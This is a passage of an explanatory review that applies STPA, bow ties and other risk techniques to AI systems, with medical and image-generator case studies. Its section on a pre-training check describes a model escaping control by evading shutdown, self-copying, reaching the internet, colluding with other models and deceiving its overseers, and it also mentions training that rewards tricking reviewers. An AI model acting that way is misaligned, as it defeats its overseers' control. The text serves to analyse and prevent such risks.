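The criteria also left room for judgement. Koessler and Schuett rejected fault trees, event trees (which trace the possible outcomes of one initial event) and cause-consequence analysis (which combines the two) as too simple. But they kept the bow tie, though they acknowledge that its left side amounts to a fault tree and its right side to an event tree. They defend the choice on the grounds that a bow tie concentrates on controls. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list cause-consequence analysis and the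 bow tie as a single entry.

Koessler and Schuett gave each of the ten techniques one of three grades:

| Grade | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies (structured lists of risks); the Delphi technique (experts make forecasts, read one another's reasons anonymously and revise); risk matrices (grids that rank risks by likelihood and consequence) |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; the fishbone method (tracing a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking why); causal mapping (a group draws how events influence one another); bow tie analysis |
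| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (experts estimate how each event would change the likelihood of the others); STPA; checklists |

STPA is in the lowest grade, alongside a technique that can take several months. But Koessler and Schuett did not mean companies to choose only one technique. For example, STPA produces no likelihoods, so a company could get those from a Delphi exercise. If the experts are too uncertain, the company could draw a risk matrix that uses vulnerability instead of likelihood. Vulnerability depends mainly on whether the right controls exist and work, which analysts can examine with STPA or a bow tie analysis. This would help the company decide which of STPA's many findings to deal with first.

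### A check before a training run

Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company use STPA before training or fine-tuning a new model, to assess whether the company could control an unusually capable and possibly dangerous system. AI companies had mostly assessed risks before releasing a model. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, which Schuett led, 94% agreed that these companies should also assess risks before training.

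The system in their example consists of the model, the hardware and software used to train it, and the people involved. The loss is that the model escapes human control. The hazards are that it avoids shutdown, copies or improves itself, gains access to the internet, or collaborates with other models. To prevent these, the company would set constraints, such as physical barriers that limit what the model and the people working with it can reach.

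The controllers include engineers, researchers, managers, automated mechanisms and other AI systems. They can shut the model down or change its architecture, and they get feedback from evaluations they run during training. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a controller might fail to respond to a warning because the model has deceived or manipulated it. Elsewhere they imagine a researcher who talks with a model for so long that he secretly comes to believe it is conscious, and connects it to the internet to "liberate" it.

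Koessler and Schuett give only an outline of the analysis. They do not draw the control structure or specify a command and context for their unsafe control action. A complete entry might be that the engineers do not halt the run while the model is copying itself to outside hardware. An analyst would then look for reasons why, and some would have nothing to do with deception. The evaluations might take place at fixed points in training, and the copying might begin just after one of them. Or an engineer might see the warning but need a manager's approval to stop an expensive run, and the manager might dismiss the warning because the last three were false alarms. The second scenario leads to the requirement that the engineer on duty can halt the run without approval.

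Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably most helpful for controlling AI systems, rather than aligning them. The only reason they give is that its developers designed it for inherently dangerous systems. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for instance, constrain what can happen to the fuel rather than make it harmless. The check before training likewise assumes that the model may be dangerous and tests whether the people and machines around it could contain it. To align the model, developers would have to change what it pursues, which requires knowing what their training produces, and STPA can't be used to find that out.

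The distinction is not entirely sharp, because training is also a form of control. In one common method, human reviewers score a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that score well. Touzet and colleagues give an example FMEA entry in which this process rewards answers that trick the reviewers. An analyst using STPA could describe the same flaw as reviewers approving a bad answer because the feedback they receive does not show that it is bad. STPA could therefore help a developer find weak points in its alignment work, though it may not show how to fix them.

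### Reservations about STPA

Koessler and Schuett consider complexity the main limitation of STPA. The method has its own theory and vocabulary, and analysts need a lot of time to learn and apply it.

Koessler and Schuett also write that there is no standardised approach to using STPA, citing a 2020 textbook by Marvin Rausand and Stein Haugen. This needs some qualification, because Leveson and Thomas's handbook, to which Koessler and Schuett refer companies, sets out the steps in detail. But two teams can follow the same steps and reach different results. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from their sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods and argue that STPA at least leaves a record of each judgement for others to check.

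The remaining reservation is that analysts using STPA may find different causes rather than more causes. Koessler and Schuett call this comparatively minor, but it affects how a company should use the method. If the findings only overlap, a company that replaces older techniques with STPA will find some new causes but miss others that the older techniques would have revealed. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend STPA as a complement to other techniques.

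Koessler and Schuett advise starting with bow tie analysis and using STPA to expand on complex issues. A company that lacks the time or skill could commission a consultancy or research organisation to do the STPA.

A bow tie takes less effort. For *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 developers at IBM each drew one for a risk in an AI agent they had worked on, as one of several tasks in an interview of about an hour. The researchers used the diagrams to learn what controls the developers had, and did not compare bow ties with another method. The developers could list controls such as human oversight and limits on access, but they lacked reliable ways to find out whether the controls worked, and drawing a bow tie does not provide one.

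### The same example in a bow tie and in STPA

Koessler and Schuett draw up a bow tie for one of the hazards in their training example, a model that copies itself. The causes include access to extra hardware and the model's ability to persuade people to help. Preventive controls include keeping the computers off outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. One consequence is that nobody knows whether they have found every copy, so the reactive controls include automatic detection of copies and a plan for responding to the incident. Their STPA outline covers many of the same points, so it is hard to see what the extra work of STPA would add. A smaller, invented example shows the difference more clearly.

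Suppose a city library has an AI assistant on its website that uses a timetable to answer questions about opening hours. A librarian at the main branch corrects the timetable once a week, using reports that visitors send through a button on the page. Any branch that closes unexpectedly hangs a sign on its door with directions to the nearest open branch.

In a bow tie, the central event is that the assistant tells a visitor a branch is open when it is closed. One possible cause is that the model makes up an answer, and the control is an instruction to use only the timetable. Another is that the timetable is out of date, and the control is the librarian's weekly correction. The other side of the bow tie shows the consequences. The visitor wastes a trip, but the sign limits the inconvenience. Later visitors may get the same wrong answer, but the report button should stop that. Each cause and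 consequence has a control, and the analysis has taken perhaps 15 minutes.

In STPA, the loss is the wasted trip, and the hazard is the assistant giving out the wrong hours for a branch. The librarian controls the timetable, and the visitors' reports are her feedback. One unsafe control action is not correcting the timetable when a branch has changed its hours. The analyst then has to explain why a conscientious librarian would leave it uncorrected.

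Imagine that one branch starts closing early on Fridays. The staff hang up the sign, and visitors who arrive too late read it and walk to the other branch. They have no reason to report the mistake on the website. The librarian receives no reports and concludes that the timetable is right, so the assistant keeps repeating it. The sign helps visitors, but it also removes the feedback she depends on. A better language model would not help, but the library could require staff to enter the closure in the timetable whenever they hang up the sign.

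A careful analyst could find this problem with a bow tie. More elaborate versions include escalation factors, conditions that make a control less effective, such as "visitors rarely report mistakes." But the diagram has no line connecting the sign to the button, or the button to what the librarian believes. The analyst has to think of these connections unprompted, whereas STPA requires the analyst to explain the librarian's mistaken belief.

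The quarter of an hour was probably enough for opening hours, so Koessler and Schuett's advice makes sense there. But the bow tie looked complete, and a team that starts with one may not notice that an issue is complex, because the diagram leaves out the interactions that make it so. Koessler and Schuett say that competition between AI companies is too complex for a bow tie, but they give no general rule for when to move on to STPA. A team might do better to decide by looking at the system itself, for example by checking whether several people or programs rely on the same feedback.

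### What a review can establish

Koessler and Schuett did not test any of the ten techniques. They credit "the inventors of the technique" with the claim that STPA identifies more causes. They graded each technique on their own judgement of how useful it would be and how much effort it would take, and other reviewers could apply the same criteria and reach different grades.

Experiments can address the question more directly. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), for example, found that students identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, but took longer. It did not include bow ties, but *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) compared them with STPA for an automated water quality system.

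The review is most useful for its openness about method. Koessler and Schuett published their criteria and an appendix explaining why they left out about 35 other popular techniques, so a critic can dispute a particular exclusion. They give AI developers good reason to consider STPA. They also warn that none of these techniques, alone or together, will be enough for catastrophic risks, and that companies also need methods made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

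### How later work has treated the ranking

Several later publications list STPA, the bow tie or both without ranking them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a system safety approach helpful and lists the bow tie but not STPA. Its closest entry to STPA is "safety analysis", a way to anticipate how component failures could lead to hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends that entry to interactions between subsystems, human factors and environmental conditions, and gives STPA as an example. It lists the techniques alphabetically and says that evidence on whether AI risk management practices work in the real world is still limited. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the bow tie among structured techniques that are not yet widely used to assess AI risks.

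Touzet and colleagues disagree with the preference for qualitative techniques. They argue that developers should build scenarios and then estimate how likely and harmful each one is, because scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. They bring back fault trees, event trees and FMEA, and treat STPA as one more way to build scenarios. In their STPA example, an automated check approves a harmful request that a user has disguised, and the human override comes too late. STPA can identify that sequence, but a developer following their advice would still have to estimate how often it would happen.

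Carlucci and colleagues think such estimates are not yet possible for loss of control, because there are no past catastrophes to draw on. They cite Koessler and Schuett when they set aside the bow tie, fault trees and FMEA and use STPA and two related methods instead, although the review had advised starting with the bow tie. They leave out the bow tie because it needs an identifiable event at its centre, and people may lose control of an AI system too gradually for there to be one.

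## Case studies of medical AI systems

Two groups of researchers have applied STPA to medical AI. In a paper first posted in 2024, Rismani and colleagues analysed an infection alarm for newborns and a program that sets insulin doses. A team centred on the Naval Postgraduate School in California had earlier analysed the risk scores that many American doctors see before they prescribe an opioid.

All of these are narrow AI systems. None of the analyses investigates an accident, and the patients harmed in them are hypothetical. The prescription scores are in everyday use, so there is some separate evidence about their errors. The infection model was running in "shadow mode", making predictions for research while clinicians treated patients without it, and the insulin program existed only in research.

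Rismani and colleagues chose systems whose developers they could talk to. For the infection alarm, the lead author met the model's developer and a data scientist, then relied mainly on the paper the hospital's researchers had published. For the insulin program, the lead author worked with two specialists in the type of machine learning involved, one of whom developed algorithms for insulin dosing. They met regularly during 2023, monthly according to the main text and bi-weekly according to the supplement. The lead author carried out the four steps, compared the resulting hazards with the literature and the experts' knowledge, and passed the analyses to the co-authors for review.

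### A sepsis alarm for preterm infants

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that a baby catches from its surroundings after the first week of life. Preterm babies are especially vulnerable, and the infection can damage several organs or kill. It is hard to recognise because the early signs resemble those of other conditions. Laboratory tests such as a blood culture, which detects bacteria in a blood sample, often confirm the infection only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, but these have side effects. An alarm could prompt an earlier test, but it could also lead doctors to treat a healthy baby.

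*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023) describes the model, which researchers at the university hospital in Utrecht trained on records from 2008 to 2019. They matched 292 infected infants with 1,497 who had no positive blood culture, all born at 32 weeks of pregnancy or earlier. The inputs came from heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the hospital routinely records every minute. Rismani and colleagues call the model a linear regression, but the Utrecht researchers report results for logistic regression, a related technique that estimates the probability of an outcome.

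At the moment doctors first suspected sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen infected infant a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one 73% of the time. The researchers also replayed the infants' whole hospital stays, with a new prediction every hour. The model detected at least 47% of the infections before doctors suspected them, while raising no more than three alarms a day. The researchers took three as the threshold for alarm fatigue, the point at which staff start to disregard alarms because there are too many.

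Rismani and colleagues divided the project into three system boundaries and analysed each one separately. The losses were the same for all three: death or injury, wasted time, damage to the reputation of the doctors and the hospital, loss of the infants' privacy, and poor quality of care or technology.

| Boundary | Controllers | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
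| Data collection and processing | The data collection team, the hospital's database manager and the data processing team | 5, including mislabelled training data | 9 | The data team did not ask physicians what to collect |
| Model development and evaluation | The data scientist or the whole development team | 5, including output that nobody can interpret | 12 | Developers tested the model on idealised assumptions about clinicians |
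| Clinical use | The physician and, in one version, the alarm system | 3, including a late diagnosis | 12 | Frequent false alarms taught physicians to ignore the system |

One data hazard is that the training data include information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, doctors might order a particular test whenever they are worried about a baby. A model trained on those orders would score well on old records by recognising the doctors' suspicion. On the ward, it would sound the alarm just after the doctors became worried, which is too late to be useful.

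The Utrecht researchers had already taken care to leave such information out. Their paper was also the main source for the STPA, so this entry is poor evidence that the method finds dangers developers have overlooked. It does show that the analysis should place the danger with the people who select the data, long before a physician sees an alarm.

### From an alarm to a late blood test

For the clinical boundary, Rismani and colleagues examined three relationships. The physician orders blood cultures from the laboratory, the physician diagnoses and treats the infant, and the warning system sends alarms to the physician. Their loss scenarios include both too many alarms and too few. The scenarios fit together into a complete chain, given here in the order in which the events would happen:

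1. The developers set a low threshold for the alarm so that it catches more infections. It also goes off for many healthy babies.
2. After weeks of false alarms, the physicians stop taking the system seriously.
3. A baby develops sepsis and the alarm sounds. The signs are ambiguous, so the physician believes that this is another false alarm and that the baby is at low risk.
4. The physician does not order a blood culture. This is the unsafe control action, and its context is that the infant has late-onset sepsis.
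5. By the time the symptoms are unmistakable, the infection has spread. The physician orders the test and prescribes antibiotics, but the diagnosis is too late, which is the hazard.
6. The baby dies, which is the loss.

Everything on this list can happen even when the monitors, the model and the laboratory work as designed, because the earlier alarms have distorted the physician's mental model of the baby.

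Raising the threshold, the obvious remedy, makes the alarm sound less often but also keeps it silent for some infected babies. Physicians who have come to trust the alarm may take its silence as a sign that a baby is well and delay the blood culture. The unsafe control action, the hazard and the loss (the baby's death) are the same as before, but the mistaken belief has a different cause.

Rismani and colleagues did not write safety requirements for this case, but an engineer could derive some from the two scenarios. The hospital might require that its rules for ordering a blood culture never treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to wait. It might also show physicians how often recent alarms were correct, so that they base their trust on the system's record rather than on their memory of the last night it performed badly.

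Rismani and colleagues say they left nurses and parents out of the diagram for this boundary to simplify it. But without a nurse in the diagram, an analyst can't find an important scenario. A nurse may notice that a baby looks unwell before the physician does, and the physician may discount the nurse's concern because the alarm is silent.

### When physicians must follow the alarm

The chain above assumes that physicians can decide for themselves how to respond to an alarm. Rismani and colleagues drew a second diagram for a hospital that requires physicians to use the system.

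The software is identical in both diagrams. In the first, the physician is at the top and the alarm is feedback, one piece of information among several. The two main control actions are ordering the test, and diagnosing and treating the infant. In the second, the warning system is above the physician, and its alarm is a third control action because it constrains what the physician does next.

Where the analysis records an alarm's failure to sound depends on whether the alarm is classed as feedback or as a control action. If it is feedback, the analyst records the failure in the fourth step, as a possible cause of the physician's omission. If it is a control action, the failure is itself an unsafe control action. The published total of twelve includes alarm failures, so it fits the second classification better.

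The change also affects who can stop an error. A physician who doubts an alarm can normally examine the baby and wait. Under a strict requirement, a false alarm could lead straight to antibiotics for a healthy baby, unless the hospital gives physicians a way to overrule the alarm. The developers who choose the alarm threshold would then be making part of a clinical decision, and the hospital would need to hold them responsible for it.

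Many hospitals would probably fall somewhere between treating the alarm as advice and treating it as an order. A hospital might officially leave the decision to physicians but ask for a written explanation whenever they ignore an alarm. On a busy night, this could make the alarm work much like an order. The analyst therefore has to find out how the ward uses the alarm in practice, which may differ from the official policy.

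### What an accuracy audit would miss

Rismani and colleagues argue that auditing the model alone would not reveal the hazard of a misdiagnosis. The model could pass an accuracy or fairness test, and a baby could still die because a physician misread an imperfect alarm or trusted it too much.

Suppose 100 babies develop sepsis and, as in the Utrecht figures, the alarm gives early warning for 47 of them. In one hospital, physicians watch the other 53 as closely as they did before the alarm was introduced, so those babies are no worse off. In another, physicians watch less closely when the alarm is silent, and some of the 53 get their blood test later than they would have without the alarm. An auditor who runs the model on stored records would get 47 out of 100 for both hospitals.

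However, this argument applies to a narrow audit, and the Utrecht researchers had done more than that. They counted alarms as well as correct predictions, set a limit to avoid alarm fatigue, and asked medical experts whether the model's explanations made clinical sense. They did not need STPA to see that too many alarms would be a problem. Their simulation could not include physicians' reactions to the alarms, because the doctors in the old records had never seen one. A trial on a ward could measure those reactions, and from the STPA its designers would know to check whether blood tests come later when the alarm is silent.

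Rismani and colleagues also claim that the linked boundaries help an analyst locate the source of an error. If a wrong alarm contributes to a misdiagnosis, the inadequate control may lie in the data. For example, the training records may have lacked a condition found on the ward, and the data team and the model team may have had no channel for discussing it. The inadequate control may also lie in how the developers trained the model or in a physician's misunderstanding of the alarm. These failures can combine, as when a gap in the data produces a slightly misleading alarm and the physician lacks the training to question it.

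### Insulin doses set by reinforcement learning

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin and have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Some patients use an artificial pancreas, in which a sensor measures glucose continuously, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it.

The second case is a Canadian project that uses reinforcement learning (RL) as the controller. In RL, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest reward. The project aims to fit the dose to each patient. Clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses and recruit few people from minority groups, so the standard dose may suit these patients less well.

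Rismani and colleagues again drew three boundaries: the agent working inside an artificial pancreas, the design of the agent, and the use of the device in patient care. The first contains the agent, the pump, the glucose sensor and the patient. It has only two hazards, an insulin dose larger than the patient needs and one smaller. The researchers used these hazards to identify 17 unsafe control actions, such as the agent setting too large a dose or the pump delivering insulin at the wrong time.

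Rismani and colleagues then listed seven loss scenarios that apply to many of the 17. Two concern the agent: poor design or training, and a badly designed reward. Three concern the sensor, which may give wrong readings, break, or take readings more or less often than the system expects. The last two are damage to the pump or its tubes, and a pump that is not calibrated to the agent's commands. They call this an initial list. Most entries name a single fault, which Leveson and Thomas advise against, so working out how an overdose would happen takes further analysis.

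Suppose the glucose sensor gets stuck at a high reading. The agent has no other information about the patient, so it sets a large dose, and the pump delivers it. The patient's glucose falls, but the reading does not, so the agent sets another large dose. The diagram contains no direct feedback from the patient to the agent or the pump, so a patient who starts to feel faint can't correct the agent's information. An engineer might require a second source of glucose readings, a button that lets the patient stop the pump, and a limit on the total insulin the agent can order over several hours.

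**A badly specified reward.** In this scenario the sensor is accurate, but the developer made an error at the design stage by rewarding the agent for lowering high glucose quickly, with no penalty for what happens afterwards. The agent learns to give large doses because these earn the most reward in training. Once in the device, it sets a higher insulin dose than the patient needs whenever glucose is high. The first boundary shows only the excessive dose. The second includes the developer's choice of reward, an unsafe control action that someone could have corrected years earlier.

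The research behind this case, *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023), points out that a drug takes time to act and then keeps acting. Standard RL methods assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. The current glucose level alone does not, because insulin from earlier doses is still acting, so an agent that sees only that level could easily give an overdose.

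They represent the insulin still acting on the patient as a running total. At each step, the total is a fixed fraction of the previous total plus the latest dose:

effective dose now = λ × previous effective dose + latest dose

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the drug and the patient. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the agent gives 4 units three times in a row because glucose has not yet come down. The effective dose is 4 after the first injection, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. An agent without the running total would choose its next dose as if none of this insulin were still in the body. In STPA terms, that agent has an inadequate process model, which a perfect glucose sensor would not fix.

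Basu and colleagues gave the agent the running total along with the glucose reading. They found no widely accepted reward, so they designed one to discourage overdoses. If glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200 milligrams per decilitre, the agent loses 100 points and the trial run ends. It loses 1 point if glucose is under 100 and not clearly rising, or over 150 and still rising. The reward also penalises large doses. They tested the method on a virtual patient in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

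An STPA team might still want to discuss whether this careful reward should apply the same 100-point penalty at both extremes, since a severe low is usually the more immediate danger. The penalty for large doses makes the agent more cautious, but a physician might still want the two extremes to count differently. The diagram for the second boundary includes a doctor who gives the developer feedback, which would have to cover questions like this.

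### Where the social risks went

Rismani and colleagues report that all 17 unsafe control actions in the first boundary concerned functional faults, such as a wrong dose or an inaccurate reading. None related directly to social or ethical risks, even though the project began with a worry about who gets left out of clinical trials.

The choice of boundary explains most of it. The first boundary encloses a device and a patient, and the goal is to give the right dose at the right time. If the agent tends to give too little insulin to people from a poorly represented group, an analyst using this boundary will record "smaller dose than needed" for each patient but miss the pattern across patients, because the diagram contains only one patient at a time. Using the second boundary, the same researchers did identify a narrow training environment that excludes underrepresented populations and leads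 to ineffective dosing.

The third boundary adds other people, including physicians and caregivers. Its hazards are that the physician misdiagnoses the patient's condition or can't monitor the patient. Caregivers may misread an alert, and physicians may prescribe the device for someone it does not suit or avoid prescribing it for someone it would help. The last of these partly concerns access. Rismani and colleagues note that only patients with the means use an artificial pancreas today, but they did not count unequal access as a loss.

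The list of losses matters as much as the boundary. Privacy is on the list for the sepsis alarm but not for the insulin device, although a sensor that measures a patient's glucose all day collects sensitive information. The analysis of the insulin device therefore could not link any unsafe control action to a loss of privacy, however carefully the analysts completed the third step. An analyst who finds no social risk inside one boundary should check the next boundary and the list of losses before concluding that the risk is absent.

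### Risk scores for opioid prescriptions

The third case is software already in routine medical use. American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of who has received opioids and other controlled drugs, and many now add a score that is supposed to indicate a patient's risk. The Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *BOP PDMP Overview NarxCare* (2024) describes one such product, NarxCare, which automatically analyses the state's data and can display its scores in a patient's electronic medical record.

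In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a score of this kind. They confirmed that 27 of the 51 jurisdictions they checked (the states and the District of Columbia) used a machine-learning score as a major part of their program. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, a longer 2023 paper by most of the same researchers, repeats the analysis and adds one of facial recognition in policing.

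The researchers had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they analysed a "notional" score they pieced together from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and studies that had rebuilt similar models. The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert completed the first analysis in a two-week sprint.

They began with about 30 losses and reduced them to five groups:

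- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- benefits and harms that fall unequally on different groups
- social or economic injury, such as damage to a patient's reputation or job
- damage to the quality of healthcare
- patients driven to crime or unsafe treatment

They identified 11 hazards (10 in the 2022 paper, which counts scores that are too high or too low as one hazard). They analysed two of the seven main loops in their control structure. In the patient care loop, the program supplies the score. In the data decisions loop, developers define the problem and choose the data. They found 13 unsafe control actions, four in the first loop and nine in the second.

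In the patient care loop, a patient's score defaults to zero if the program has none, and a doctor may then prescribe too much to someone who is susceptible to addiction. A score that is too low has a similar effect. A score that is too high can lead a doctor to withhold the best treatment or drop the patient.

Doctors have their own reasons to do this, because the program also monitors them. In the researchers' model, it tracks the quantity of opioids each doctor prescribes and the average score of their patients. It sends warning letters to doctors who exceed a threshold and may report them to law enforcement where state law requires it. The easiest way for a doctor to improve these figures is to stop seeing patients with high scores. The researchers relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

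Suppose a woman with chronic pain has moved house twice and filled her prescriptions at several pharmacies. These facts contribute to the high score the model gives her. Her new doctor, who has already had a warning letter, declines to continue her medication. She tries two other practices, then gives up on the medical system and buys pills illegally. Nobody checks their strength, and she dies of an overdose, while the doctor's figures and the state's record on opioid prescribing both improve.

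Jatho and colleagues trace this danger to mismatched aims. States adopted the scores to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the developers trained the model to minimise drug diversion, which means that people illegally pass on medicines they got on prescription, abuse them, or take them for something other than what the doctor had in mind. These aims match only if less diversion leads to fewer deaths. The woman in the example never diverted drugs, and the attempt to prevent diversion contributed to her death.

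The researchers support this with national statistics. Prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted monitoring programs, while overdose deaths kept rising. In 2022 they claimed only that these figures did not refute their concern, which was suitably cautious because many other things changed over the same period, including the supply of illegal fentanyl. The 2023 paper introduces the same trends with "Indeed", which makes them sound like stronger confirmation than they are.

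The 2023 paper also states that the mismatch came up in the first steps of the STPA analysis, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to identify it. The comparison is not quite fair, because fitting a known problem into an analysis is much easier than discovering it, and the team had read the earlier research before drawing its diagrams.

### How often the scores are wrong

STPA doesn't produce error rates, so the researchers took them from the economist Angela Kilby, who had built models using data and inputs similar to those behind the commercial scores. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and these made up only 37% of all the patients the score should have flagged.

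In a population of 100,000, the top 1% is 1,000 patients, of whom about 110 need help and 890 do not. If those 110 are 37% of everyone who needs help, about 300 people need it, and roughly 190 of them score below the cut-off. A doctor who turned away every patient in the top group would be wrong about eight times for each time the score was right, and would still miss most of the people at risk.

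These figures describe Kilby's models, not NarxCare itself, for which the evidence is mixed. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* cites an independent study that found the product effective as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Bamboo Health sells NarxCare, but the study had federal funding. Drug Policy Facts' *Concerns Regarding Unregulated Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces a passage reporting that the patients most likely to get falsely high scores were those with more severe pain and those who were widowed, on leave, retired or disabled.

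Both findings can be true, because a score may be reliable enough to help decide which patients a doctor should talk to for longer but far too unreliable to decide which patients a doctor should refuse. Whether a high score leads to a longer conversation or a refusal depends on the warning letters, the pharmacy's rules and the time available for the appointment, all of which lie outside the model. This dependence is the strongest support in the three cases for analysing the wider system. The evidence of false positives also shows that one of the hazards on the researchers' list, a score that is too high, occurs in practice, but it does not establish how many patients have lost treatment or died as a result.

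*Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the FDA has the authority to regulate these scores as medical devices and should use it. The FDA had not done so when the article appeared. An STPA could help a regulator decide what to require of a vendor, but the published tables would need more work first. Most entries only list, by number, the hazards they could lead to. For example, the entry for a badly chosen model objective links it to every hazard except a leak of the score, but does not give the circumstances that make an objective unsafe. Leveson and Thomas require that context, and without it nobody could yet turn the entry into a rule that a vendor might pass or fail.

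### What the three cases can show

The cases show that analysts can carry out the steps of STPA for quite different kinds of medical AI without examining the model's internals. One lead analyst did so with help from a few experts, and a team of seven completed part of the analysis in two weeks using public documents. The results are specific enough to dispute. For example, a hospital could object that the sepsis diagram should include a nurse.

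The case studies do not show how often any of the hazards occur. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions for the insulin device and 12 for the sepsis alarm on the ward, but this does not mean that insulin dosing is more dangerous, because the totals depend on how many control actions the analysts drew. Rismani and colleagues counted the sensor's glucose readings among the insulin device's control actions. An analyst who treated them as feedback would have obtained a lower total for the same device.

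There is also no reason to think the lists are complete. Some gaps are visible because the analysts described their choices, such as the missing nurses and the five control loops that the prescription team left for later. Other gaps will be harder to see. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* acknowledges that the results of an STPA depend heavily on the experts in the team, and the prescription team included no doctor, pharmacist or patient. The paper also calls the method "repeatable", but showing this would require a second team to independently find similar hazards.

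Neither group reports that a developer changed a system because of its analysis, so there is no evidence yet on whether patients would be safer. The sepsis alarm is a good opportunity to collect some. While it runs in shadow mode, the hospital can record how long physicians take to order a blood culture for babies who turn out to be infected. If the hospital later switches the alarm on, it can compare the times before and after for babies whose infections the alarm missed. Longer delays after the switch would suggest that physicians had begun to rely on the alarm's silence, as in the loss scenario.

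## A case study of image generators, and what the cases changed in the method

The third system that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed in *From Silos to Systems* is a text-to-image generator, a program that artists use to produce pictures from written prompts. It is unlikely to injure anyone. The harms are things like a demeaning picture, a failed commission, or poor results for some cultures. The case therefore tests whether STPA is useful for harms that engineers would not normally call accidents.

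Most of the analysis comes from an earlier paper, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both STPA and FMEA to image generators. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reused the STPA analysis when they adapted the method for AI. The 2023 team interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or released such models, and held a workshop of three 90-minute sessions with 15 artists who already used them. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each of three system boundaries, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

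The researchers call this a proof of concept. They took the data-processing steps from a public description of the data behind Parti, a Google image generator, and assumed a plausible division of work between teams rather than analysing a particular company.

They based the losses on what the artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity in the images, accessibility (who can use the tool), efficiency, quality and reputation. The same six losses apply to all three boundaries.

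| Boundary | Controllers | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | The responsible-AI team, the product team and the automated filters | A training set with poor matches between text and image, with harmful content, or without diverse representation | 22 |
| Model integration | The same two teams, a prompt filter, the image model and an image filter | The tool produces an image that does not match the prompt, no image at all, or an unsafe image | 16 |
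| An artist's use | A client, a filmmaker, a viewer, the tool and the finished video | The filmmaker cannot make the video, cannot meet the client's requirements, or makes a video that spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

### From an overloaded team to a flawed training set

In the data boundary, the responsible-AI team decides what a good training set may contain, and the product team builds the model. One control action is a message from the responsible-AI team telling the product team what to filter out. The message becomes unsafe if it arrives too late, and Rismani and colleagues linked this delay to all three hazards. The supplement to the 2024 paper gives several connected reasons why a competent team might be late.

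Suppose five product teams request a review in the same fortnight. The responsible-AI team has no standard policy, so it has to think through each request from scratch. One product team has not explained who will use its tool, so the reviewers set its request aside until they know more. That team has a launch date, which everyone assumes takes precedence. When it hears nothing from the reviewers, it concludes that the usual filters will do and processes the data with filters left over from an earlier project.

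The requirements arrive after the filtering has finished. The old filters have missed kinds of harmful images that nobody considered for the earlier project, and have discarded images and captions that the new tool's users would need. The training set is now in a hazardous state because it contains harmful content and lacks some groups of people. A model trained on it may later produce a sexual image of a real person, or fail to draw a scene from an artist's own culture. The artist finds the tool useless, and the company's reputation suffers.

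No filter broke, and each team did something reasonable with the information it had. An audit of the finished model might detect the bad images, but it would not reveal that the requirements had been waiting in a queue. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon note that feedback is missing between the people who prepare the data and the people who set the requirements, and they suggest that the company might need to formally approve data quality. An engineer could go further and require that nobody start training until the reviewers have either sent their requirements or confirmed the default filters. An overloaded team would then delay launches, but managers would notice the overload.

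### New words and an old filter

One of the filters in this boundary removes non-English text. Rismani and colleagues realised that it might also remove English words that are new or that only certain groups use. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the filter could make the tool less useful to artists from those groups.

Suppose teenagers in one city coin a word for a hairstyle, and people post photographs of it online with the word in the captions. A filter that relies on an older vocabulary discards the captions as foreign text. The model never learns to associate the word with the hairstyle, so a filmmaker from that city who types the word gets a picture of something else. The filter works as its designers intended, but their understanding of English is out of date.

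The researchers described this hazard as the impact of English-word filters on lexical change, or changes in vocabulary, and believed that nobody had recognised it before. Their argument supports only a narrower claim, that changes in language make a filter worse over time. The filter would affect the language itself only if people also stopped using words that image tools do not understand, and the researchers offer no evidence of that. Identifying the hazard is still useful, because a developer could look for it by sampling the captions the filter rejects. It is not evidence for STPA in particular, since the FMEA also identified the hazard.

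### Integration and use

At the second boundary, the product team combines the image model with two filters, one for prompts and one for finished images. The responsible-AI team designs the filters. The analysis exposed another missing line of feedback here, because the product team adjusts the model without seeing what the image filter blocks.

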